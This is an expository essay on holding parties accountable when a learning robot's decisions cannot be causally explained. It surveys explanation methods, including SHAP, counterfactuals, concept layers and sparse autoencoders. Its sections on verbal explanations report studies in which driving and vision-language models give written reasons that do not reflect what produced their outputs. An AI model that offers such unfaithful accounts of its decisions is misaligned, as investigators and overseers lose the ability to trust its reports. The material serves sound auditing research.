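# Accountability for the decisions of learning robots when no causal explanation is available

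## Learning robots and the purposes of accountability

A learning robot's movements come from a neural network trained on data, whereas an older machine would follow rules an engineer wrote. Companies are preparing to use AI-driven robots in ordinary workplaces. The logistics firm GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to place up to 1,000 humanoid robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). If a learning robot injures someone, investigators may be able to reconstruct each of its movements and still not find out why the network produced them. They then lack a causal explanation, meaning an account of what made the robot act as it did, where changing that cause would have changed the action.

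Investigators can try to extract a causal explanation of the robot's decision from its network. They can also establish who approved the robot, who permitted or instructed what it did, and who supervised it, and hold those parties to account. How far this makes up for a missing explanation depends on what accountability is meant to achieve.

### How a learned policy differs from a programmed controller

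Control engineers use "controller" and "policy" interchangeably. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines a controller as a function, u = π(x, r). At each time step, it takes the current state of the system x, and possibly a reference signal r such as a path to follow, and returns a control input u, such as a motor command. In a programmed controller, an engineer writes π, for example as a rule that a vehicle brakes when its scanner measures an obstacle closer than two metres. After a collision, anyone can read the rule, look up the measured distance and check whether the rule, the scanner or the brakes failed.

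Writing π by hand is very hard when the input is a stream of camera images. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that someone has to build software that picks out the relevant features and then devise a mapping from those features to motor commands. Machine learning produces the feature extraction and the mapping together. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents behaviour cloning as a form of supervised learning. The training data pair the situations an expert met with the actions the expert took, and the network learns to reproduce the pairing. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of an expert's example, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. According to Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a model of the robot's physics has no built-in guarantee of stability or safety, and the opacity of modern learning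 methods is one obstacle to verifying them.

Such training produces a learned policy, a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) writes one as πθ(A | o, g), the probability of a short sequence of actions A given the robot's observation o and the instruction g. Everything the network has learned is stored in θ, its parameters or "weights", a very large set of numbers. θ contains no written rule such as "brake for people". If the robot brakes, it does so because training set the numbers so that inputs like the present one produce braking. The formula also gives a probability rather than a fixed response. The kind of model used in the paper turns random noise into a movement step by step, so the same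 image and instruction can produce different movements.

A robot's actions also change its later inputs. A robot that takes a corner too wide has a different view a moment later, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, call this a closed loop. It makes small errors dangerous for a policy trained on demonstrations, because an early error may carry the robot into a state that the demonstrator rarely visited. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that another error is more likely there. An accident can therefore begin some time before the impact, in a movement that looked harmless.

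The cause of a failure can also lie outside the network. Gao and colleagues imagine a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. The term "missed grasp" describes only the outcome, and identifying the cause requires evidence from the separate components.

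After an accident, a robot may no longer be running the network that caused it. Gao and colleagues distinguish running a policy, where new observations change the next action but not the weights, from training it, which changes the weights. They add that new weights need validation before release, and that releasing them does not by itself activate them on any robot. A person has to carry out each of these steps or set up the software that does.

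Developers have begun to run the cycle during normal operation. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats deployment as a continuing source of training rather than its end point. Sixteen two-armed robots sent their experience to a shared learner, which periodically sent back an updated policy, and average success over eight tasks reached 95%. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the fleet had up to 96 robots, and success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Robots on the same task could be running different versions of the policy at the same time. After an initial phase with human experts, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The network learned to imitate actions from the robots' own successful attempts, so no person had demonstrated those actions.

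These are large gains, but only in how often the robots complete the task. A new policy can complete the task more often even though no one has checked that it still brakes for a person as reliably as the one it replaced.

### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" has no settled meaning. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. The most useful definition here is a narrow one that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens developed for the institutions of the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

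For a robot accident, the actor might be the supplier, and the forum might be a court or a safety inspectorate. A company that publishes its robots' logs on a website is transparent but not accountable, because no particular forum examines the logs and nobody has to answer questions about them. A company that answers every question but cannot face consequences is, on Bovens's view, only providing information. The consequences need only be possible, and he counts bad publicity as well as fines. Answerability, which means giving reasons that others can question, is one part of accountability.

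For Bovens, the actor who gives an account is a person or an organisation. Cranefield and Oren consider what it would take for software agents to give accounts of themselves and answer follow-up questions, but they propose this as a research programme. For now, somebody else has to give an account of the robot's decisions.

Scholars' definitions differ on whether accountability requires a causal explanation of the robot's action. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, for whom accountability includes establishing facts and assigning causality as well as judging conduct. On that reading, the process is incomplete when an action is unexplained. Bovens asks the actor to explain the actor's own conduct. A supplier can say what tests it ran before it released an update, and why it thought them sufficient, without knowing why the network failed to brake.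 Bovens's definition leaves more room for holding people to account when the network is opaque, but it also makes it easier for a supplier to give a good account of its procedures without the injured person learning why the robot acted as it did.

Explaining the network would also not settle who must answer for its decisions. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) divide accountability into responsibility, answerability and liability to sanction. They argue that delegating work to software strains all three, even if the software is fully understandable. Their example is a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with a scoring program. Her managers have trained her badly, given her too little time and encouraged her to use the program for every case, even those it does not suit. She can state her reasons truthfully,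 but nobody should accept them, because she does not understand the program and its limits well enough to explain or justify the ranking. Her managers share responsibility for the ranking because their choices led her to rely on the program.

Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or its head, or any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to his or her contribution. Bovens considers the individual approach the fairest for punishment, but it is also the most demanding, since the forum must know what each person did. Learning machines raise the further worry that every individual contribution may be too slight or too innocent to carry the blame, which philosophers discuss as the "responsibility gap".

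### Five purposes

For governments, Bovens lists the purposes of accountability as democratic control, checks on power, and learning, with public legitimacy and catharsis as indirect benefits. Cranefield and Oren report a list from work on public services that is closer to the needs of an injured person: putting the failure right, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. For injuries caused by robots, five purposes cover most of these aims.

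1. Identifying who must answer. Until someone knows which people and firms had a part in the robot's action, there is nobody to question.
2. Compensating the injured. Somebody has to meet the medical bills and lost wages. The party that pays need not be one that did anything wrong.
3. Sanctioning and deterring. A penalty responds to bad conduct, and the prospect of one changes conduct beforehand, since people who expect a forum's disapproval adjust what they do.
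4. Preventing a repeat. Someone has to change the robot, the site or the procedures so that the same thing does not happen again, and others who run similar robots need to hear of it.
5. Giving reasons to those affected. Bovens observes that a public hearing after a disaster lets victims voice their grievances and makes those involved justify or excuse themselves, which can help to bring a painful episode to a close.

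An arrangement can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. An insurance fund may compensate a worker within weeks but give her no account of what happened. Heavy sanctions may deter carelessness, but they also give a supplier a reason not to disclose a fault that other operators need to know about. Cranefield and Oren cite an older finding that people who expect to be held accountable become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. This caution may be welcome when a robot can injure people, unless the change is a safety update.

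### Three questions about an incident

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robot Accident Investigation* that robot accidents deserve investigations as rigorous as those into air and rail accidents. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) rehearsed such an investigation in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the witnesses and studying data from an event recorder, a device that stores what a robot sensed, computed and did. The investigators had to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

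With a learned policy, the "why" in that list becomes two questions. One is why the policy chose the action, which concerns a network and its inputs, and the other is who put the robot in a position to take it, which concerns people. Together with what happened, that makes three questions, and answering one may leave the others unanswered.

*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) uses the example of a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase to distinguish finding out what happened from deciding who is responsible. An hour later the vase is broken. The robot's log records only when its bumper touched something. Contacts with the walls usually come about 30 seconds apart, or five seconds apart when the robot is turning, so a contact after 15 seconds suggests that it hit something unexpected, probably the vase. But the robot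 may have hit a cat, and the startled cat may have knocked the vase over. The owner may be responsible if the manual ruled out rooms with fragile objects, or the manufacturer may be responsible if the manual allowed them and the robot could not detect a vase. Kacianka and colleagues accept that "We do not know" will sometimes be the best answer an investigation can give.

The official summary of a 2019 accident explains why a driverless vehicle injured a worker, but does not name whoever changed the vehicle's software beforehand. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, relies on this summary, which comes from the US workplace safety regulator. An employee was labelling pallets beside the vehicle. Its software had excluded the area where she stood, until "someone" changed it to mark the area as free.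 The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her against another pallet. A coworker tried the emergency stop, which failed. The summary can explain the vehicle's movement because the cause was an ordinary setting that a person could read.

### An invented warehouse accident

A hypothetical warehouse illustrates the reverse case, in which the people are known but the cause is not. The warehouse uses a robot to carry goods along aisles where people also work. A learned policy steers the robot and decides when it brakes. The robot normally runs in slow mode, which caps its speed. The supplier installs an updated policy. Some time later the robot, travelling fast, hits a worker in an aisle and injures her.

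The site manager had lifted slow mode for that aisle. A remote assistant, a person who responds to the robot's requests for help or guides it from a distance without driving it continuously, had separately lifted slow mode for that trip. Either act alone would have let the robot go fast. Nobody can explain why the updated policy did not make the robot brake.

Good records would answer most questions an investigator might ask about the people involved, such as who installed the update and when, and who lifted slow mode and for what purpose. But even with complete records, the manager can argue that the robot would have gone just as fast without the manager's permission, because the assistant had also given permission, and the assistant can argue the same about the manager. Both are right, even though the robot went fast only because people had allowed it to.

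The supplier updated the robot before the accident, but that does not show that the update caused it. The supplier can describe its tests even if it cannot explain the failure. This uncertainty about the cause may not matter much for the worker's medical bills, but it matters a good deal if the supplier has installed the same update on other robots, because someone must then decide whether to leave the update in place.

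## Explaining a decision after the fact

Suppose investigators of the warehouse accident have the version of the policy that was running and the robot's camera images. They can feed the last images before the impact into the network as often as they like and try to find out why the robot did not brake. Whatever they find is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the decision by a method that played no part in making it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action in one situation. After an injury, investigators usually start with a single action.

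An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, and investigators have no separate record of the network's reasons to check it against. If the policy starts from random noise and the robot did not store that noise, investigators can at best explain why braking was unlikely.

### Scores for each part of the input

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part of it affected the network's output. Let f(x) be the braking command that the network returns for an image x. The simplest map uses the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the command would change if pixel i became very slightly brighter. Other maps are made by blurring one patch of the image at a time and measuring how much the command changes. Because the gradient describes only tiny changes, it may be zero everywhere when a robot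 is already braking as hard as it can, even at the pixels showing the worker it is braking for.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes larger changes and needs no access to the inside of the network. The program divides the image into n patches, greys out a random selection of them, records the network's output and repeats this many times. It then fits a weighted sum to the results:

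g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey, and altered images that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the scores. They describe g, which approximates the network, and only near this one image. A network that brakes only when legs and a torso appear together does not behave like a weighted sum, so separate scores for the legs and the torso would misdescribe it. The scores also depend on how the analyst divides the image into patches.

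SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the network's output when only the inputs in S keep their actual values. The last bracket is the change in output when input i is added to the group. The fraction weights the groups so that φᵢ is the average of these changes over all possible orders of restoring the inputs.

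Suppose braking strength runs from 0 to 1 and only two patches matter, a worker's legs and her reflective vest. The network returns 0 with neither visible, 0.2 with only the legs, 0.6 with only the vest and 1 with both. Restoring the legs adds 0.2 if they come first and 0.4 if they come after the vest, so their score is the average, 0.3. Restoring the vest adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes after the legs, so its score is 0.7. The two scores add up to the whole effect, 1.

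If either patch alone would have produced full braking, each scores 0.5, even though covering just one would have changed nothing. The score is an average over hypothetical images, so an investigator who reads it as "half the cause" will be wrong about the actual image.

SHAP also has practical problems. Twenty patches form more than a million groups, so SHAP usually estimates the average from a sample of them. The analyst must also fill in the missing patches. Using grey squares or patches copied from other photographs produces images unlike anything in the training data, and the analyst may learn little from the network's response to them about how it behaves in an ordinary aisle.

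### Tests of saliency maps and scores

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the network's reasons should change. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular way of sharpening the gradient picture, stayed much the same after the researchers randomised the upper layers. They looked rather like the output of an edge detector, which picks out the outlines in an image without using any network. A crisp outline of the worker in the aisle is therefore weak evidence that the policy responded to her.

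A method can pass this check and still mislead. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how other researchers had used saliency maps to support claims about the strategies of agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and a good player opens a tunnel that lets the ball get behind the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims for it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks and the tunnel together to other positions. The highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel, so position on the screen seemed to matter as well. In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. When the researchers altered the display, changes in the highlighting corresponded poorly to changes in how the agent played. They concluded that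 saliency maps can suggest hypotheses, but that experiments are needed to test them.

Both studies tested particular methods on particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about scores that are "complete" and "linear", as SHAP's are. Complete scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for some baseline, such as a blank image. Scores are linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. For a sufficiently rich class of models, using such scores to infer how the output would respond to a change near the actual input may be no better than guessing. The scores depend on a comparison with the baseline, and a flexible model can behave in very different ways near the actual input without the scores changing.

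Some SHAP scores can still be right despite the theorem. But investigators with a specific question, such as whether the robot would have braked in better light, can often get a better answer by changing the input and running the network again.

### The smallest change that alters the action

A counterfactual explanation answers a question of this kind. The investigator looks for the input x′ closest to the actual input x for which the policy π chooses a different action:

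minimise d(x, x′) subject to π(x′) ≠ π(x)

The method takes the recorded input, the policy and a distance d, and returns an altered input. A possible result is "The robot would have braked if the worker had stood half a metre further left."

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) solves this problem exactly for small worlds. Someone first describes each situation by a few variables, such as the positions of a taxi and its passenger. The distance between two situations is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus one for every other variable that differs. The program checks the policy's action in every situation at distance one from the actual situation, then at distance two, and so on. The nearest situations with a different action are the counterfactuals. The program also collects the connected region of situations around the actual one where the action stays the same.

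In a simple taxi game, a fully trained policy chose to pick up the passenger in a region of three situations, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should. In another situation the policy drove south, as it would have throughout a region of 125 situations. A half-trained version had wrongly driven north there, and any single change to the situation would have altered its choice. Knowing the size of the region would be useful after an accident. If a policy fails to brake only in a narrow set of circumstances, the accident may have been a rare coincidence, but if it fails across a broad region, other robots with the same policy are likely to repeat the failure.

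The program queries the policy itself, so its answers are true of that policy, which LIME's approximation cannot guarantee. But Elashkin and Grumberg assume that the policy always responds the same way to the same situation, and that a person has already divided the world into meaningful variables. They acknowledge that counterfactuals are harder to interpret if the variables are raw pixels, and that exact search requires a lot of computation when the region is large. An exhaustive search is infeasible for a camera image, which has many thousands of pixels.

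Even a perfect search might not produce a useful explanation when the input is an image. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too faint for a person to notice can alter an image classifier's output. The smallest change that makes a robot brake may be a faint speckle across the picture, which satisfies the formula but doesn't help the injured worker understand the decision. Researchers therefore require the altered image to look realistic, often by using a second network to generate it, but the result then depends partly on which images that network can generate.

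Continuous actions raise another problem, because almost any change to the input alters a steering angle slightly. The investigator has to decide what counts as a different action, for example braking hard enough to stop in time. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, change the actions instead of the input. Given a recorded sequence of actions, they look for the closest sequence that would have earned a higher reward. They train a second policy to propose such sequences by maximising G − λD, where G is the total reward, D is the distance from the recorded actions and λ sets how much distance matters. In their example of insulin dosing, the doses recorded over an hour earned a reward of 12.8, and slightly different doses would have earned 13.7.

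After the warehouse accident, a search of this kind could show how much earlier the robot needed to brake, which would help an engineer prevent a repeat. The search would not explain why the policy braked too late, and its result would be only as accurate as the simulation of the aisle in which the engineer tested the alternatives.

There may also be many true counterfactuals. Suppose the robot would have braked if the worker had worn an orange vest, if the site had lit the aisle better, or if the supplier had not installed the update. Each of these made a difference, but the first draws attention to the worker's conduct, the second to the site's, and the third to the supplier's. A party that wants to avoid blame can, without saying anything false, cite only a counterfactual that draws attention to someone else.

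Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, examined explanations given by a party with an interest in the outcome. They compared several explanation methods on the same decisions and found that the methods often disagreed, with no correct answer to check them against. The provider also chooses the method and its settings, and often the model itself, and an outsider who sees only the finished explanation cannot tell whether the provider made those choices to suit its own interests. Bordt and colleagues therefore doubt that a legal duty to supply such explanations would achieve much when the two sides' interests conflict. Investigators with their own copy of the network and the recorded inputs are in a much better position because they can run their own tests.

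### Explanations in words

Most people would rather read a sentence explaining a robot's action than a table of scores, and language models can now write one for any action. The sentence's value as an explanation depends on how the system produced it.

In some systems, the explanation comes from a separate model that has no access to the policy's computation. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an autonomous taxi driven by an agent trained with reinforcement learning. A language model receives the passenger's request, a short description of the chosen manoeuvre and a summary of the scene, which includes the car's speed and the distances to the vehicle ahead and the next traffic light. It then decides whether the passenger needs an explanation. The summary leaves out everything more than 50 metres away, so if the agent braked for something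 at 60 metres, the language model would have no information about it. Its explanation would be a guess based on the same evidence an attentive passenger has.

A separate explainer works better when the robot is made of parts that report what they are doing. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave each part of a household robot its own explainer. For example, a language model explained navigation by reading the navigation software's logs, while LIME explained a pizza recommender's choices by picking out the most important ingredient. A selector sent each question to the most suitable explainer. Across 180 combinations of scenario and question, this arrangement identified the root cause more often than the comparison systems and made fewer false statements. But it only works if there is a log entry or a failed step to find, and a learned policy that goes straight from camera images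 to movements may leave neither.

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation of why* (2026) presents the company's driving model, Alpamayo, as explaining its decisions "to enable transparency and safety auditing". Because the same network produces the words and the path, the words can influence the path. But the network may instead compute the path from the images and write a commentary to match.

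*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A program asks a model a question and requests an explanation. It then has an image editor alter a visual feature that the explanation cites, and little else, and asks again. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

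The model can sometimes keep its answer after the image is edited. If it recognised a car by its headlights and tyres, it can still call it a car once the headlights are gone, as long as it stops citing them. Another language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation each fit the edited image, and a response passes only if both do. Of the six models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. On the driving scenes alone, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.65. Two people checked a sample, and the automatic verdict matched theirs in 83 of the 88 cases where they agreed with each other.

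These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A higher score would still not show that an explanation is faithful because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency. They say a failure is evidence of a gap, but a model can also fail because it misperceives the edited image. The tests had the models answer questions rather than drive.

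Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether the reasoning that driving models write out affects their plans. They trained models to write out their reasoning before planning a path, and compared the effects of withholding different kinds of information. Planning became much worse without information about the car's own motion and route, but hardly changed without the written reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training, not the basis of the plan. In such a model, a written explanation that the car slowed for a pedestrian would be no evidence that the pedestrian affected the decision.

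In *Why self-driving AI fails when cameras fog up*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo in 1,996 scenarios with eight kinds of sensor corruption, such as noise and fog. When the corruption changed the model's stated reasoning, errors in its path rose sharply, and the correlation between the two was 0.99. Changes in the reasoning could therefore be a useful warning of path errors. But the correlation doesn't show that the reasoning influences the path, because the network produces both from the same corrupted images, which could cause both to go wrong. Testing for that influence requires changing the reasoning while keeping the images the same.

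Developers can also train a model's planned path to agree with its stated reasoning. NVIDIA's researchers rewarded Alpamayo-R1 (2025), an earlier version of their driving model, for producing paths consistent with its reasoning. This reduces open contradictions, but reasoning that always matches the path might still have no effect on it.

### A planner that has to use named concepts

One way to make an explanation matter is to build it into the decision. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did this in a real car, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), developed by a team from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional.

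The original planner receives a list of the objects around the car and generates 146 candidate paths. For each path i, the network computes a vector zᵢ, a string of numbers that describes the path in its surroundings. A final layer R turns zᵢ into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues replaced R with a classifier C and a new layer R′. C converts zᵢ into a short list of values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and R′ scores the path from those values alone. The car then follows the path with the highest R′(C(zᵢ)). They trained C on labelled scenes, trained R′ to choose the paths that the original planner would have chosen, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1%.

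On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar peak, although there was no vehicle there. In another test, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist while the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. The driver had noticed the low value and begun to approach more slowly.

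In the third case, the car stopped near parked vehicles. The value for "close to another vehicle" suggested that it would move off if it were further from them, and it did so once the driver had moved it away. For this test, the team used a variant in which the concept classifier runs beside the original final layer and has no influence on the path, so the explanation was post hoc even though the prediction was right.

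In an online study with recordings of these events, the displays helped 27 of 30 members of the public and eight of nine Motional drivers and engineers better understand why the car had acted as it did.

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the concept values are the only input to the final decision. Tomov (2026), one of the paper's authors, goes further in an article for Motional, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, and says that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it. The values certainly determine the path, but it is less certain that they measure the concepts they are labelled with. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says the large training set enabled CW-Net to identify concepts accurately, but the paper reports an average precision of 23%, which means that on average fewer than a quarter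 of the scenes the classifier assigned to a concept belonged to it. Kenny and colleagues argue that a poorly recognised concept can itself reveal a weakness in the planner, as with the cyclist. That is fair, but a value that is usually wrong about its concept may be carrying other information to the final layer.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured this on two simulated tasks in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. Julie Shah co-wrote both this paper and the CW-Net paper. The researchers changed the situation, for instance from a left turn to a right turn, and used Shapley values to estimate how much of the resulting change in output passed through each concept. They filled gaps with values from similar recorded cases rather than arbitrary ones, and used only combinations of concepts that occur in the data, which avoids much of the trouble with grey squares. With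 CW-Net's design, the concepts that were present carried 50% of the effect in an aircraft task with two of four concepts present, and 33% in a car-racing task with one of three present. Spreading the effect evenly over all the concepts, present or not, would give the same figures.

The standard is strict, since the absence of a cyclist can be a good reason to drive on. Still, a person who looks only at the concepts with high values would miss much of what determined the action. A new design by Rountree and colleagues trains the network so that absent concepts have little effect, and it raised the two figures to 94.5% and 89.8%. On the racing task, it copied the expert's actions less closely than CW-Net did, although both completed the course. It also needs accurate labels. When the researchers mislabelled a tenth of the aircraft data, the share fell to about 72%, even though the network recognised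 the concepts about as well as before.

Both designs explain only the last step of a decision. Kenny and colleagues can say that the car stopped because the planner wrongly registered a stopped vehicle, but not why an empty stretch of track produced that error. The designs also have to be in place before the accident. If the warehouse investigators added a concept layer afterwards, they would replace the part of the network that made the final choice, and explain a close imitation of the policy that controlled the robot when it hit the worker. Kenny and colleagues expect the approach to work for vision-language-action models, but they tested it on a planner that chooses among ready-made paths.

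### Why behaviour trees are easier to explain

Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a diagram of named steps that an engineer drew. At regular intervals, a signal passes down from the top of the tree. A condition node checks something, such as whether the battery is charged, and an action node carries out a command. A sequence node runs the steps below it from left to right and fails as soon as one does. A fallback node tries its steps in turn until one succeeds.

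Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, turn such a tree into a causal model automatically. The model's variables are node results, decisions and facts about the surroundings. The tree's structure and the engineer's knowledge of each node determine which variables affect which. To answer "Why A and not B?", the program sets a variable to a different value, cuts it off from its usual causes, works out the consequences and checks whether B follows. In their example, a robot runs a memory exercise, and a caregiver asks why it ended the task instead of repeating the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or below the robot would have repeated the sequence. The program also stores past states, so it can trace a decision to an earlier event. In simulated tests it gave correct explanations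 in real time, and it was faster and more accurate than a language model given the same questions.

The explanation is correct because its variables are the ones the robot used. An engineer wrote the frustration threshold into the tree, and the causal model contains the same threshold. An engineer could also build a causal model of a neural network, since every step of its arithmetic is known, but its variables would be an enormous number of unnamed quantities. Saying that "unit 40,212 was at 0.8" would not explain the decision to a caregiver or a court. Finding out whether groups of these quantities correspond to anything a person would recognise is itself a research problem.

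Researchers have tried to solve this problem by training a readable model to imitate the network. Saulières lists 34 such works, half of which use decision trees. Each of the readable model's own decisions can be explained, but as Elashkin and Grumberg note, imitations do not match the original everywhere. Accidents often happen in unusual situations, where the imitator had few examples to learn from, so the match is less reliable there.

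A robot can also combine the two, with a behaviour tree that uses a learned policy for some of its steps. If the warehouse robot worked like this, the rule for slow mode could be a fallback node that permits high speed when either the site manager or the remote assistant has lifted the limit. Love and colleagues' method could then correctly explain why the robot was allowed to go fast, and a search would show that slowing it down required withdrawing both permissions. However, driving along the aisle would be a single action node with the learned policy inside it. The tree would show that this step was running when the robot hit the worker, but not why the policy did not brake.

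## Finding the cause inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a network's unnamed quantities stand for and how the network uses them. Researchers developed most of its tools on language models and have only recently applied them to robot policies. After the warehouse accident, these tools might show whether the policy represented the worker internally. If it did, an investigator would still have to find out why the robot did not brake, which is much harder.

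### Splitting the network's activity into features

Each layer of a vision-language-action model outputs a vector, or list of numbers, for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming action. These vectors are the network's activations. In OpenVLA, an open-source model, each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the network represents far more quantities than each vector has numbers. It therefore spreads each quantity over several numbers, which also help represent other quantities.

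A sparse autoencoder is a smaller second network that undoes some of this mixing. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of strengths α₁ to αₘ, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

x̂ = c + α₁u₁ + … + αₘuₘ

Each uᵢ is a feature, meaning a fixed direction in the space of activations, and αᵢ is how strongly that feature is on. The constant c is the same for every input. Training on recorded activations makes the following sum as small as possible:

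‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + … + αₘ)

The first term grows when the rebuilt vector is inaccurate, and the second grows when many features are on. The weight λ sets the balance between them. A feature that matches one recurring quantity keeps both terms small, because a single direction can rebuild that quantity wherever it occurs. The training uses no labels, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

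Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on OpenVLA. On one set of tasks, about fifty features were active at a time, few enough for a person to read through. But the autoencoders' reconstructions missed about a fifth of the variation in the original vectors, and a cause could lie in the missing part.

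Features that closely fit a network's activations may still omit what the robot needs in order to act. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder instead of its own. The robot succeeded in 81% of attempts when the autoencoder treated each part of the coming action separately, but in only 3% when it averaged the parts first, even though the averaged version captured more than 95% of the variation in the activations.

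### Naming the features

Researchers usually name a feature by describing what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. Ahmed and colleagues replaced this judgement with a fixed rule in their system, MIND. They tested it in simulation on OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5, and on a physical arm running π0.5. The arm put a pot and its lid on a stove and stacked cups.

The researchers first listed concepts that describe either the present state, such as "bowl grasped", or the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was on, and the feature was on at least 5% of the time the concept was true. The feature also had to have been on at least 50 times. They kept the name only if it passed the same test on recordings they had not used to choose it. On OpenVLA, names for both states and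 actions passed, but none did for the individual numbers in the activations, random directions or an untrained copy of the model.

The two thresholds are very unequal. When the "bowl grasped" feature is on, the robot has almost certainly grasped the bowl, but an investigator can conclude much less when it is off, because a feature can be given that name even if it is off 95% of the time a bowl is in the gripper.

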